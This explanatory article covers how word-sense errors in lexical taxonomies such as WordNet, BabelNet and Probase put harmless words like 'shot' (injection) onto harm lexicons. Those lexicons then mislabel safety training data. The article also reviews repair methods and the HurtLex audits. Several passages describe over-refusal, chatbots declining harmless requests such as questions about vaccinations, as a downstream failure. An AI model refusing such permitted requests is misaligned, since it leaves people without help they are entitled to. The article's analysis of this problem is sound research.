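# Word sense errors in automated taxonomies used to label safety training data

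## Word senses, category trees and safety labels

Programs that look for dangerous or abusive text often start from a list of words. Developers use these programs to label large collections of text. They then use the labelled text to train classifiers, which sort new messages into harmful and harmless, and chatbots, which learn from labelled requests what to refuse. Some of the word lists come from databases that arrange words in a tree of categories, with "rifle" under "weapon", for example. This works well for "rifle" but badly for "shot", which can mean a pellet from a gun or an injection. If "shot" is on a weapons list because of the pellet, a sentence about a flu shot can enter the training data with the label "weapons".

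That mistake is a sense error, which means giving a word the wrong meaning. It can be in the category tree itself or arise only when a program applies the list to a text.

### The senses of "shot"

WordNet, a machine-readable dictionary from Princeton University, has seventeen noun entries for "shot" and one adjective, for silk that changes colour with the angle of view. A dictionary site reprints the WordNet 3.0 list under the title *Search Result for "shot"*, and SABDA's *Word Study*, part of a Bible-study site, adds the category above each sense. In shortened wording, the nouns are these:

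| No. | Sense | Category directly above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | firing a projectile | propulsion |
| 2 | pellet fired from a gun | missile, projectile |
| 3 | stroke at a ball | manoeuvre, play |
| 4 | chance to do something | opportunity |
| 5 | person who shoots | expert |
| 6 | continuous piece of film | photograph |
| 7 | injection | medical care |
| 8 | small drink of spirits | small quantity |
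| 9 | cutting remark | remark |
| 10 | guess | estimate |
| 11 | snapshot | photograph |
| 12 | metal ball for the shot put | sports equipment |
| 13 | charge used in blasting | explosive charge |
| 14 | blow that injures | blow |
| 15 | attempt to score | attempt |
| 16 | any attempt | attempt |
| 17 | launch of a missile or spacecraft | rocket launching |

Each row is one sense, or distinct meaning, of a word. On a generous count, six of them (1, 2, 5, 13, 14 and 17) relate to guns, explosives, missiles or injury. The other eleven do not belong on a weapons list.

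*WordNet* (Miller, 1995) treats a vocabulary as a set of pairs, each joining a form (a string of letters) to a sense. A form that occurs in more than one pair is polysemous, and about 17% of the words in WordNet were polysemous at the time. Linguists often reserve "polysemy" for related senses and use "homonymy" for unrelated senses that happen to share a form, such as the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball. Here "polysemy" covers both, because they cause the same kind of error in a matching program.

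The building block of WordNet is the synset, a set of words that share one sense. "Injection" and "shot" form one synset, "pellet" and "shot" another. Synsets connect through the relation "is a kind of": the broader term is the hypernym and the narrower one the hyponym. A taxonomy is a tree or graph of terms joined in this way. The copy of the database at sanat.csc.fi's *WordNet* has "pellet, shot" under "missile, projectile", and that under "weapon". Hypernymy is transitive, as Miller notes, so a pellet is a kind of weapon by way of being a kind of projectile. ("Ammunition" is a handy gloss for this sense but not WordNet's own filing. The "ammo" page at SABDA has cartridges, shells and even "powder and shot" under ammunition, without plain "shot".)

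All of this holds only for sense 2. The category directly above the injection sense is medical care. *Unsupervised Sense-Aware Hypernymy Extraction* (Ustalov, Panchenko and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the general point with "apple", which is a kind of fruit when it means the food but not when it means the company. Hypernymy, the "is a kind of" relation, holds between senses, but Ustalov and colleagues found that most programs that extract it from text return pairs of words without identifying their senses.

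Grouping a word's senses on one page can mislead readers even when the underlying data are sound. ConceptNet is a large graph of general knowledge that draws partly on WordNet. Its page for the noun "shot", *en shot (n)*, lists eight broader terms, including projectile, remark, expert and sports equipment, but not medical care. Someone who used that page to decide where the word belonged would find the projectile sense but miss the injection sense.

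### Who built WordNet and BabelNet

The psycholinguist George Miller started WordNet at Princeton in the 1980s, and it was compiled by hand. *Ten Years of BabelNet* (Navigli, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2021) gives its size as around 117,000 synsets. Princeton no longer actively updates it, but an open-source successor is still being updated.

WordNet lists the senses of a word but has no means of choosing between them, which Miller described as an unmet requirement. Choosing the right sense from context is called word sense disambiguation. People do it without noticing. Miller's example is a sentence about a man who nailed the board across the window, which people understand without considering a board of directors.

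BabelNet, from the Sapienza University of Rome, extends the synset across languages, so its synset for "dog" also holds *chien*, *cane* and *Hund*. Software did most of the early work. *BabelNet* (Navigli and Ponzetto, 2010) describes a program that linked Wikipedia pages to WordNet senses by comparing the words that surround each. For example, the page on balloon aircraft shares "airship" with one WordNet sense of "balloon", while the other sense is associated with "toy" and "doll". Where Wikipedia had no equivalent in a language, a machine translation system supplied one.

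Navigli and Ponzetto tested the links against a sample of 1,000 pages that an annotator had matched by hand, and 81.9% of the links the program proposed were right. A wrong link is the plainest kind of sense error. It attaches a page about one thing to another meaning of that thing's name. The translations were somewhat less accurate for synsets that exist only in WordNet, where human judges accepted about 72% of the synonyms.

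Those figures are for the first release. Navigli and colleagues report that by version 5.0, experts had checked more than 90% of the Wikipedia links by hand, and the precision of the mapping had risen above 99.5%. Some of the work is still automated, however. A neural network attached the entries from Wiktionary and scored 92% on a measure that combines correctness and completeness, and BabelNet's website described version 5.3 as the product of "automatic integration". Version 6.0, released in November 2026, covers 3,086 languages. All these error rates are for general vocabulary, and the rate among words for weapons, drugs or abuse could be higher or lower.

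### From category tree to refusal

Several steps lie between a category tree like these and a chatbot that declines to discuss vaccinations. No published study seems to follow one error through all of them. Different studies measure individual steps, and the connections between those steps are inferences.

The taxonomy comes first. Dictionaries, encyclopedias or large amounts of raw text go in, and a graph of terms comes out.

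Next, a developer picks a category and collects the words beneath it. The result is a harm lexicon: a list of words, often in categories, for finding or labelling harmful text. Suppose the category is WordNet's "missile, projectile". The synsets directly beneath it at sanat.csc.fi contain arrow, bullet, slug, dart, seeker, pellet, shot and spitball. As synsets they are fine. As bare strings they match job seekers, garden slugs, the arrow keys on a keyboard and the flu shot. (The spitball is a different trouble. The sense is right, but the thing is a wad of chewed paper.)

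This second step is easy to overlook because WordNet's entry for "shot" is correct. Ordinary text doesn't include sense numbers, so a plain word list drops them, and "shot, in sense 2, is a weapon" becomes "shot is a weapon", which is useless. A sense error can therefore come from a mistake in the taxonomy or from dropping the sense numbers of a correct one, and checking the taxonomy by hand fixes only the first kind.

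In the third step, a program labels text by searching it for words in the lexicon. WordNet's example for sense 7 of "shot" is "the nurse gave him a flu shot". The program labels this sentence "weapons" because "shot" is a listed word.

Baruah, Somandepalli and Narayanan (2021), in *Representation of Professions in Entertainment Media*, applied these three steps to a harmless subject. They took a US government taxonomy of 6,520 occupations, expanded it with WordNet synsets, and searched the subtitles of about 136,000 films and television programmes. "Conductor" can mean a musician, a fare collector or a substance such as copper, so they added a disambiguation step to discard uses that did not refer to jobs. The makers of a harm lexicon could add the same step.

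The fourth step is to train a model on the labelled text. This produces either a classifier that reproduces the labels on new text or a language model that tends to refuse requests resembling those labelled harmful. The trained model does not always repeat a labelling error. It may learn to disregard "shot" next to "flu" if the training data include many correctly labelled sentences about vaccination, but with only a few it may learn the mistake as a general rule.

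In the final step, the system uses a person's message to decide whether a post stays up or whether a chatbot answers. When a chatbot declines a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. Some systems skip the training and apply the word list to users' messages, so an error from the third step reaches users directly.

Lexical taxonomies are only one source of safety labels. Human annotators supply many by reading each text and marking it according to guidelines. Others come from language models, which developers use to label millions of texts according to a written policy on what counts as harmful. Annotators and models both use the whole sentence as context, so they are less prone to sense errors than a word list, though not immune. Developers may also combine these sources, for example by using a lexicon to select the texts that annotators then label.

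### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter runs over 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The counts are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 66 | 198 | 264 |
| Not flagged | 34 | 9,702 | 9,736 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 66 out of 264, or 25%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, 66 out of 100, or 66%. The other 198 flagged messages are harmless, so their flags are spurious. The false-flag share is the percentage of all flags that are spurious, 75%, which is one minus precision. The false positive rate is the percentage of all harmless messages that are flagged, 2%.

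The filter flags 2% of harmless messages, which is the error rate that matters to people who write them. But 75% of the messages it flags are harmless, so anyone who trains a classifier on the flagged messages will be using "harmful" examples that are mostly mislabeled.

The gap depends on how rare harm is. If *p* is the harmful share of all messages, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

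false-flag share = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*].

With *p* at 1%, this gives the 75% above. On a test set that is half harmful, the same filter with the same *r* and *f* has a false-flag share of only about 3%. A low share on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to the share in what the filter would collect from ordinary traffic. Some papers add to the confusion by calling the false-flag share the "false positive rate", so it is safer to check which denominator a paper uses.

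Researchers also use precision to grade taxonomies, counting "is a kind of" links instead of messages, but it can miss sense errors completely. Ustalov and colleagues remove the sense labels from their extracted links before scoring them, and count a pair as correct if any sense of the narrower word falls under any sense of the broader one in the reference taxonomy. With WordNet as the reference, "shot is a kind of weapon" counts as correct even if the taxonomy attached that link to the sense of "shot" that means an injection. A taxonomy could therefore score 100% and still produce a word list that flags messages about vaccinations.

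### Spurious flags with other causes

A lot of harmless text is flagged for reasons unrelated to the word senses in it, and disambiguation would not help in those cases.

Mistranslation is the problem most closely related to word sense errors in labelling. The Spanish verb *explotar* can mean to explode or to exploit, and a poor translation might turn a sentence about working a copper mine into one about blowing it up. The mistranslation comes from confusing two senses, but the resulting English sentence does describe an explosion, so a filter that interpreted the English correctly would still flag it.

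A text can also mention a word without using it. A forum moderator who posts a list of banned slurs has written each one in its offensive sense but has insulted nobody. Harmless talk about a harmful topic is a separate case. When a student nurse asks how surgeons treat a gunshot wound, the label "weapons" fairly describes the topic but is a poor reason to block the question.

The remaining cause is that annotators disagree about what is offensive. One example sentence in Baruah and colleagues is a complaint about "that damn vet" who keeps ordering tests. Annotators who understand every word will still label it differently, some as abuse and others as ordinary grumbling.

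A rough way to separate sense errors from other causes of false flags is to replace the suspect word with an unambiguous synonym for what the writer meant. When "flu shot" becomes "flu injection" in "The nurse gave him a flu shot", nobody has a reason to flag the sentence. The exploding mine, the list of slurs, the gunshot wound and the damned vet would all keep whatever made them look harmful. Unless annotators record a reason for each false flag, the share of false flags combines all these causes and gives only an upper limit on the share caused by sense errors.

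## How sense errors enter automatically built taxonomies

Handmade databases like WordNet are accurate but small. WordNet 3.0 has about 82,000 noun synsets. Probase, which a program compiled from billions of web pages, covers tens of millions of concepts and entities, but it links words rather than senses. A word with two meanings gets a single node, and facts about both meanings attach to it.

Schmelzeisen and Staab (2019) report in *Learning Taxonomies of Concepts and not Words using Contextualized Word Representations* that automatic taxonomies usually merge the senses of a word, and typically learn only the most common one. One of their examples, "morning star", could appear on a weapons list because it names a type of weapon as well as the planet Venus.

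Programs find hypernyms by matching sentence patterns, comparing word vectors or prompting a language model. Each method merges a word's senses at a different point.

### Sentence patterns

In 1992 Marti Hearst proposed searching text for phrasings that signal a hypernym, like "X such as Y" or "Y and other X". The program stores the noun phrases on either side as a pair, counts how often each pair appears, and adds pairs with high counts to the taxonomy. *On the Transitivity of Hypernym-Hyponym Relations in Data-Driven Lexical Taxonomies* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "famous basketball players such as Michael Jordan", from which the program records that Michael Jordan is a famous basketball player.

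Suppose the text contains "the shop sold shot and other ammunition" and "the clinic gives shots and other treatments". A reader can tell which sense of "shot" each sentence uses. The program that builds the taxonomy reduces "shots" to "shot" and stores two pairs, (shot, ammunition) and (shot, treatment). It doesn't store "shop" or "clinic", which help show that the senses differ. Processing more text only raises the count for each pair and doesn't separate the senses.

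WebIsA, a public collection of more than 400 million such pairs from the web, has the problem on a large scale. Gupta and Harkous (2017), in *Taxonomy Induction Using Hypernym Subsequences*, looked up "apple" and found over 12,000 candidate hypernyms. "Company" came first, with 5,536 occurrences, and "fruit" second, with 3,898. A builder who keeps only the top candidate turns every apple into a company. Keeping the top two puts orchards and iPhones under the same node. (The list also has "orange" and "everyone", which are plain extraction noise and have nothing to do with senses.)

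Both kinds of noise are common. Panchenko, Ustalov and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Hypernymy Extraction with Distributional Semantic Classes*, took up to five of the most frequent hypernyms for each word from the same web-scale database and asked crowdworkers whether each was correct. Precision was 47.5%, so more than half of the links were wrong. The workers judged pairs of words, so the figure doesn't separate sense errors from other mistakes.

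### Word vectors

A pattern works only if both words occur in the same sentence. Word vectors don't have this limit. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the contexts where a word occurs, so that words with similar contexts get similar lists.

Nikishina, Panchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Studying Taxonomy Enrichment on Diachronic WordNet Versions*, used vectors to add new words to an existing taxonomy. Their program finds the ten words whose vectors are closest to that of the new word, on the assumption that these are things of the same kind. It looks up the hypernyms of those ten in the taxonomy, and the hypernyms of those hypernyms. Each candidate *h* then gets the score

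score(*h*) = *n* × sim(new word, *h*),

where *n* is the number of times *h* turned up and sim is the similarity of the two vectors. The highest scorers are the program's suggestions. For "duck", good suggestions would be "waterfowl" and "bird".

This method gives each word one vector, so it merges the word's senses before the search for hypernyms begins. The program computes the vector for "shot" from text about sports, medicine, drinks and guns. If most of that text is sports news, the nearest words will be ones like "kick" and "goal", and the injection sense may have no effect on the result.

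Models such as BERT compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word, which should keep its senses separate. But Nikishina and colleagues needed one vector per word, so they averaged the vectors for its occurrences, which mixed the senses again. On English nouns their best BERT version scored 0.253, against 0.400 for fastText, an older method with one fixed vector per word. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards correct answers near the top of the list. For the Russian word for "emoji", the BERT version returned "person", "device", "flatterer" and "hypocrite". Schmelzeisen and Staab had proposed keeping the occurrences separate, clustering them and treating each cluster as a synset, but they only outlined the method and did not test it.

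The same experiments produced the most striking error figure in this literature. The test words were nouns and verbs that editors had added to later versions of WordNet and its Russian counterpart, RuWordNet. The editors' own choices served as the answer key, and a parent or a grandparent counted as correct. Nikishina and colleagues found that at least 60% of the words were too difficult for the models. They then read through the failures and described five types:

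| Type of error | Example | Expected | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours related but not of the same kind | delist | get rid of | remove, delete |
| Only one of several senses found | latakia | tobacco; city; port | tobacco |
| Too broad or too narrow | midweek | day of the week | time period, season |
| Poor word vector | falanga | torture | fish, bean, tree |
| Gap or mistake in the answer key | emeritus | retiree | professor |

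*Taxonomy Enrichment with Text and Graph Vector Representations* (Nikishina, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2022) repeats the 60% figure and the five types, so this is one finding reported twice. The paper also reports that its best system's first suggestion was right for 31% of new English nouns.

The 60% covers all types of failure, not only sense errors, and neither paper counts each type separately. Most of the test words have only one sense in the answer key, and the system placed fewer than 30% of those correctly, except among Russian nouns, where it placed almost half. Much of the failure therefore involves words with no second sense to confuse. The system did even worse on words with several senses and handled extremely few of them correctly.

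A taxonomy that records only one sense of a word can cause errors in word lists copied from it. "Latakia" is both a tobacco and a port city in Syria. If a program files it only under tobacco and a developer copies the tobacco branch into a list of drug terms, the list will match news from the city. When a word's most common sense is the harmless one, the program files the word only under that sense and it never reaches the list. A list of violent terms would also miss "falanga", a form of torture that the program filed with fish and beans, but a bad vector caused that error.

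### Hypernyms written by language models

A language model can also write the hypernym itself. In *TaxoLLaMA*, Moskvoretskii, Neminova and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 44,772 examples from WordNet. Each example has a word, its definition in brackets and the correct hypernym. For "tiger", whose definition mentions a large striped feline, the hypernym is "big cat".

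The definition is meant to specify the sense of the input word, but the model answers with a bare string, so only the lower term of each link has a known sense. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried to make the model add WordNet's sense codes to its answers, but it put the same number after every hypernym. The missing senses can cause errors when a program joins links by matching strings. If the model correctly answers "shot" for "buckshot" and "treatment" for "shot" defined as an injection, the program will conclude that buckshot is a treatment.

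The researchers listed error types from about 200 examples they read by hand, merged these with types proposed by ChatGPT, and had ChatGPT sort the errors from nine test sets. About 75% of the errors were answers that were too broad, such as "plant" for "weed" where the answer key had "vascular plant". "Conceptual ambiguity", the category closest to a sense error, ranged from none of the errors in the music set to 15% in general English and 18% in Spanish. Its unweighted average across the nine sets was about 7%. In one such error, the suggestions for "giant red paintbrush", a wildflower, included both "paint brush" and "larkspur".

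These are shares of the errors, not of all answers, and a chatbot classified the errors. The prompts also included definitions, so the share would probably be higher for words given without them. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and current models are far better at working out what a word means, so the TaxoLLaMA figures, like the 60%, are best treated as historical.

More recent work builds the definitions into the method. *BoostTaxo* (Ling, Qin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of terms and a root topic. It fetches a definition of each term from Wikipedia, and a language model rewrites the definition to fit the topic. A small model then judges every pair of terms in sentence frames similar to Hearst's, such as "A is a kind of B", while a separate step looks for terms with similar definitions. A larger model ranks and scores the resulting candidates, then adjusts the scores to account for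 the tree's structure. Finally, an algorithm picks the tree with the highest total score.

Ling and colleagues introduce the definitions to handle ambiguous words like "apple". Each term still gets only one definition, and therefore one sense. This is what a developer wants for a tree about weapons, where "shot" would be defined as pellets and correctly placed under ammunition. But a list of the tree's words without their definitions would still match "flu shot", just as a list copied from WordNet would.

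Nobody seems to have published a count of sense errors in taxonomies built by the language models of 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *TaxoBench* (2026), which analyzes errors in 1,000 model-made taxonomies of research topics. It found a badly balanced structure in 83.4% of them and missing core branches in 77.5%. Its four groups of errors cover coverage, the choice of siblings, parent-child logic and overall shape, with none specifically for word senses. Research topics tend to have long, unambiguous names anyway. *Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models to Increase the Connectivity* (2025) is more relevant to word senses. It tests models on adjectives from Open English Wordnet, with and without definitions, and notes that they have difficulty with disambiguation.

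### Why "is a kind of" fails between words

A developer can collect everything below a category because the "is a" relation is transitive. For example, a pellet is a projectile and a projectile is a weapon, so a pellet is a weapon. Transitivity holds between word senses but not between words.

A word-level taxonomy links word *a* to word *b* if some sense of *a* falls under some sense of *b*. If *a* links to *b* and *b* links to *c*, then *a* falls under *c* as long as both links hold for the same sense of *b*. But the links can hold for different senses of *b*, in which case *a* may not fall under *c*.

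Liang and colleagues give the example that pasta is a dish and a dish is a utensil, but pasta is not a utensil. Both links are true, but they use different senses of "dish". Another of their examples is "tank", which in WordNet can mean a container or an army vehicle. A water tank is a tank, and a tank is a military vehicle, so a developer who collects everything under "military vehicle" from a word-level taxonomy could end up with water tanks.

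Some chains fail for other reasons. A car seat is a chair and a chair is furniture, but few people would call a car seat furniture. This chain fails because the category has vague boundaries; "chair" means nearly the same thing in both links. Einstein is a scientist and scientist is a profession, but Einstein is not a profession, because the first link is about the person and the second is about the job.

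Some taxonomy builders require transitivity. *Comparing Constraints for Taxonomic Organization* explains that a program that accepts "beetle is an insect" and "insect is an organism" must then accept "beetle is an organism". When a word has more than one sense, as "dish" can mean a plate or a prepared food, the program has to discard a true link or add a false one.

### Everything below "weapons"

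A developer might build a weapons list from a word-level taxonomy that places "shot" under "ammunition" and "ammunition" under "weapons". The developer would start with "weapons", add every word directly under it, then add every word directly under those, and continue until no new words turn up.

The first round brings in "ammunition" and the second brings in "shot", along with "shell" and "round". The third round does the damage, because it adds everything beneath those words in any of their senses. The small taxonomy below is invented, but each link in it is true of some sense:

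| Under "ammunition" | Beneath it, in the ammunition sense | Beneath it, in other senses |
|---|---|---|
| shot | buckshot, birdshot | booster, putt, dunk, close-up |
| shell | shrapnel shell | conch, carapace |
| round | tracer | semifinal |

"Putt" and "semifinal" are on the list because a golfer's putt is a kind of shot and a semifinal is a kind of round, although neither word has a weapon sense. A reviewer who checked whether each word could ever mean a weapon would catch these two but leave "shot" in place, because "shot" is ambiguous.

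A taxonomy of senses would do better than a taxonomy of words. Collecting the terms under the pellet sense of "shot" yields "buckshot" and "birdshot" but not "putt", which falls under the golf sense. If the developer then drops the sense numbers, "shot" still matches sentences about vaccination, but the error is limited to that word. In a word-level taxonomy, the error spreads to all the terms under every other sense of "shot".

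A wrong link near the top of the tree does more damage because it also misplaces everything below it. According to Gupta and Harkous, Velardi and colleagues had shown that extraction errors are more common for general terms, mainly because these are more ambiguous. In a small check of 100 random paths through WordNet, Gupta and Harkous found that for terms higher up the paths, the correct hypernym occurred less often in the extracted pairs and ranked lower among the candidates.

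That check supports the finding about errors more than it supports the explanation. People have little reason to write "substances and other matter", so correct pairs near the top would be rare even if every word had a single sense. The practical problem is the same for someone making a harm lexicon, because "weapon", "drug" and "crime" are general terms, and the links just below them are among those that patterns extract least reliably.

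Gupta and Harkous score whole chains, such as apple → fruit → food, so that the better evidence about specific words helps to choose the parents of general ones. They assume that the first hypernym settles the sense, so once "apple" is identified as a fruit, the chain continues to food rather than to organisations. This helps within a chain, but the program then merges the chains into a graph of words, where the different senses of "apple" share a single node.

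### Testing each chain

Liang and colleagues tried to keep the word-level taxonomy and predict which chains are valid. They made training examples from WordNet using words with several senses. A chain counted as valid if both links used the same sense of the middle word, as in "water tank, tank, vessel", and invalid if they used different senses, as in "water tank, tank, military vehicle". This produced about 9,900 valid chains and 9,400 invalid ones, and their best classifier labeled 92% of them correctly.

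The most useful signal, by one of two measures, was the share of the middle word's hyponyms that also appear directly under the top word. Nearly every physicist in Probase is also listed as a scientist, so Newton, a physicist, is very likely a scientist too. The other strong signal was the number of senses the middle word has. Neither signal depends on the bottom word, so both have the same values for "buckshot, shot, ammunition" and "booster, shot, ammunition", although only the first chain is valid. Telling the two apart requires weaker signals, such as how closely the top word resembles other hypernyms that the bottom and middle words share. By that measure, "AK-47, gun, dangerous weapon" scored 0.41 and "AK-47, gun, combat skill" scored 0.04.

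They then applied a version of the method to Probase. After discarding vague terms such as "item" and pairs with only one or two words connecting them, they had 12.3 million pairs that Probase implied but did not contain. The program accepted 3.86 million of these, or 31%. In a sample of 200 accepted pairs, 92.5% were correct. At that rate, roughly 290,000 of the accepted pairs would be false.

The 69% that the program rejected includes chains that fail for reasons like the car seat's, and no doubt some true links that the program missed, so it is not a sense error rate. Still, the program rejected most of these pairs even though each had at least three connecting words supporting it, which is a strong warning against collecting everything below a category automatically.

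Liang and colleagues thought labeling word senses was too difficult for a taxonomy with millions of concepts, and also wrong in principle, because a word like "chair" doesn't divide into a fixed number of meanings. The first objection has weakened as language models have improved. The second is right about "chair" but has less force for a harm lexicon, which only needs to separate a word's harmful sense from the rest. For example, "shot" can mean a lead pellet or a vaccination, and there are no intermediate cases between the two.

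### Linking senses instead of words

Sense-aware extraction gives each sense of a word its own node. In 2016, Espinosa-Anke, Camacho-Collados et al. described a supervised method for finding hypernyms for individual word senses. Panchenko et al. and Ustalov et al. later developed methods that clean up an existing collection of word pairs without training examples.

Panchenko and colleagues first use a program to find word senses in a corpus of 9.3 billion words. For each word, the program finds other words that occur in similar contexts and sorts them into clusters, each of which stands for one sense. For "Python", one cluster contains programming languages and another contains animals. The program then builds a network around each sense from its neighbours and their neighbours. It discards the network as a mixture if less than 80% of it belongs to the same cluster as the sense itself.

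Next, the method merges the networks and keeps only connections that occur in at least 100 of them. A second round of clustering puts each remaining sense into exactly one class, such as fruits or programming languages. The evaluated version has 734 classes containing 18,028 senses.

In the last step, the program assigns hypernyms to each class. It looks up the noisy hypernyms of all the members and chooses five, favouring those that many members share and that are rare elsewhere. Every member receives those five and loses the rest. The injection sense of "shot" would ideally end up in a class with "vaccine" and "jab" and lose the hypernym "ammunition", since neither of those is a kind of ammunition. Rare words benefit too. "Mangosteen" had no hypernym in the original data, but it is labelled a fruit because it is in a class with apples and mangoes. However, mistakes also apply to the whole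 class. The five labels for the fruit class include "vegetable", so all its members, including "peach" and "banana", are labelled vegetables.

Ustalov and colleagues start from synsets that already exist, either handmade ones or ones that a program has assembled from dictionaries of synonyms. For each synset, their program collects the hypernyms of all its words and weights each hypernym *h* by

(share of the collected hypernyms that are *h*) × log(number of synsets / number of synsets with *h*).

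The program keeps the top three hypernyms. Each is still an ambiguous word, so the program compares its possible synsets with the whole set of collected hypernyms and picks the closest. For example, if the set is "fruit, food, cherry", it takes "cherry" to mean the fruit, not the colour. The full version also compares averaged word vectors to add one more synset as a possible hypernym. Finally, the program links every member of the synset to every hypernym it has chosen.

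Suppose the word pairs list both words in the synset "injection, shot" under "treatment", and also list "shot" under "ammunition". "Treatment" gets two votes and "ammunition" one, but both can stay because three places are available. The last step then wrongly makes an injection a kind of ammunition too, although no word pair lists "injection" under "ammunition". The method works best when a synset has several words that are not ambiguous in the same way.

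In the results below, "before" means the original word pairs and "after" means the output of the full method. All figures are percentages.

| Study and source of senses | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panchenko and colleagues, English, discovered classes | 47.5 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| Ustalov and colleagues, English, WordNet synsets | 64.8 | 53.2 | 18.7 | 40.0 |
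| Ustalov and colleagues, English, automatic synsets | 64.8 | 57.6 | 18.7 | 18.9 |
| Ustalov and colleagues, Russian, RuWordNet synsets | 23.5 | 37.7 | 9.8 | 41.9 |
| Ustalov and colleagues, Russian, automatic synsets | 23.5 | 25.8 | 9.8 | 17.3 |

Panchenko and colleagues based their figures on 33,719 crowdworker judgments of 4,870 links. Ustalov and colleagues checked their links against WordNet and RuWordNet, so the rows that use synsets from those databases show the method under very favourable conditions.

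Recall improved in every row, but barely for English with automatic synsets. Ustalov and colleagues' English figures show precision falling by 7 to 12 points, although they write that their method improves both measures in both languages. They attribute the weaker English results with automatic synsets to the quality of those synsets, some of which they found implausible. Precision matters more than recall for a harm lexicon, because each false link can put a harmless word on the list.

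Neither evaluation shows how many sense errors the repair removed, because both used pairs of words without their senses.

The best English precision after repair is 57.6%, so about two in five links are still wrong by the reference used. A developer would still have to check the harm categories by hand, as was done for HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words.

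## Harm labels checked by hand in HurtLex, WordNet and ImageNet

*Hurtlex*, by Bassignana, Basile and Patti, describes how people read the senses of each word in a list of offensive words and decided which senses belonged before the list was translated into dozens of languages with BabelNet. Native speakers of several languages have since checked the results.

### From Italian insults to 53 languages

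HurtLex began with *Le parole per ferire* ("Words to hurt"), a list that the linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled for an Italian parliamentary committee on intolerance and hatred. It had 1,138 entries in 17 categories, including ethnic slurs, disabilities, crimes, professions, animals and plants. Some of the words are always insults, but many are ordinary words that Italians sometimes use to hurt people. Bassignana and colleagues removed duplicates and ten words that came from idioms, such as "crocodile" from "crocodile tears", which left 1,072.

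They then retrieved every sense of every word from BabelNet. Because BabelNet includes encyclopedia entries, the results contained places and other named things that merely share a spelling with an insult. The Italian word "finocchio" had these three senses, among others:

| Sense of "finocchio" | Label |
|---|---|
| A station on line C of the Rome metro | Not offensive |
| Fennel, the vegetable | Neutral |
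| An offensive term for a gay man | Offensive |

Translating all three senses would have put a metro station on a list of hate words in dozens of languages, so the team labelled the senses by hand first. They labelled a sense "not offensive" if it had no connection with any insult, "offensive" if it was an established insulting meaning of the word, and "neutral" if it was harmless in itself but linked to an insulting use, as fennel is to the slur.

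Two experts labelled the same 200 senses and agreed on 87.6% of them. The team then split the "neutral" class in two. "Not literally pejorative" covered senses that people turn into insults by metaphor, and "negative connotation" covered unpleasant senses that are not necessarily insults, such as the main senses of "criminal". Two other experts using the resulting four classes agreed only 61% of the time.

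Some drop in agreement was to be expected, since finer classes give people more ways to disagree. More importantly, in 43% of the disagreements, one expert chose "not offensive" and the other "not literally pejorative". The team discarded senses labeled "not offensive" but kept those labeled "not literally pejorative" in one version of the lexicon, so the experts disagreed about whether to discard roughly one sense in six (43% of 39%, or about 17%). They could have understood the word and still disagreed about whether Italians use it as an insult.

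Bassignana and colleagues produced two versions of HurtLex in 53 languages. The conservative version contains translations of only the "offensive" senses. The inclusive version adds translations of the "not literally pejorative" and "negative connotation" senses.

The inclusive version of HurtLex contains errors that more careful labeling of the Italian senses could not prevent. The vegetable sense of "finocchio" is correctly labeled as a metaphorical insult in Italian, but its correct English translation, "fennel", is not used as an insult. The conservative version avoids this problem, but it leaves out insults like "pig" wherever the experts marked the animal sense as a metaphor and BabelNet had no separate sense for the insult.

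### What native speakers threw out

The most thorough audit is of the Greek list. Stamou, Alexiou and colleagues (2022), in *Cleansing and expanding the HURTLEX(EL) with a multidimensional categorization of offensive words*, began with 3,114 entries. In a first cleaning they removed the plainly incorrect ones, along with words that everyone agreed were inoffensive, such as "mozzarella". This left 2,143. They give counts for seven causes:

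| Reason for removal | Entries | Example, in English |
|---|---|---|
| English or French word | 384 | |
| Another form of a word already listed | 298 | |
| Meaningless phrase | about 194 | pudding head |
| Adjective and noun don't agree | 46 | sexual assault |
| Archaic word | 37 | capturer |
| Mixture of Greek and a foreign language | 33 | Eurasia's griffon |
| Wrongly formed word | 23 | physiognomic |

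The counts add up to 1,015, but only 971 entries were removed, so some entries probably had more than one fault. The "mozzarella" group has no separate count.

None of the seven is an ordinary sense error. "Pudding head" comes closest, because it looks like a word-for-word translation of an English term for a fool. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports the same fault in a smaller list of profanities built through BabelNet. The English "piece of tail" became "pezzo di coda" in Italian, which literally means a piece of an animal's tail and is not an idiom. Native speakers had to filter the results, and each added about four missing profanities.

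In the second stage of the Greek audit, four linguistics students classified the remaining 2,143 words as offensive in any context, offensive only in some contexts, or not offensive. At first they had only general guidance, mostly about profanity. Their agreement was 0.77 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when everyone agrees.

The group then defined 17 categories of offensive words, with rules for recognising them. One rule covers animals that Greeks associate with bad qualities, such as seals with ugliness and pigs with dirt. Their names count as offensive when applied to a person. Other categories are broader than many readers would expect, and include "poor", "medieval" and "narcissism". After three rounds of discussion, the students labelled the words again and kappa rose to 0.96.

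Stamou and colleagues kept only the 737 words that all four students judged offensive, fewer than a quarter of the original entries. Of these, 448 (14% of the original entries) were offensive in any context and 289 only in some. For example, "plant" is an insult in Greek when it refers to a person, meaning something like "nerd".

The second stage removed 1,406 words. By a rough calculation, a kappa of 0.96 means the students could have split on only about a hundred words, so they must have agreed that nearly all of the 1,406 were harmless. They agreed this closely partly because of the method. Stamou and colleagues wanted one consistent standard, and everyone in the group was a woman with at least a secondary education. A more varied group might have judged some words differently.

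The Bulgarian list shrank mostly because duplicate entries were merged. In *On a Hurtlex resource for Bulgarian*, Osenova started with 2,865 entries and merged repeated forms of the same word and variant spellings, many of which differed only in a capital letter. This removed more than half of the list, leaving 1,370 entries, before anyone considered what the words meant.

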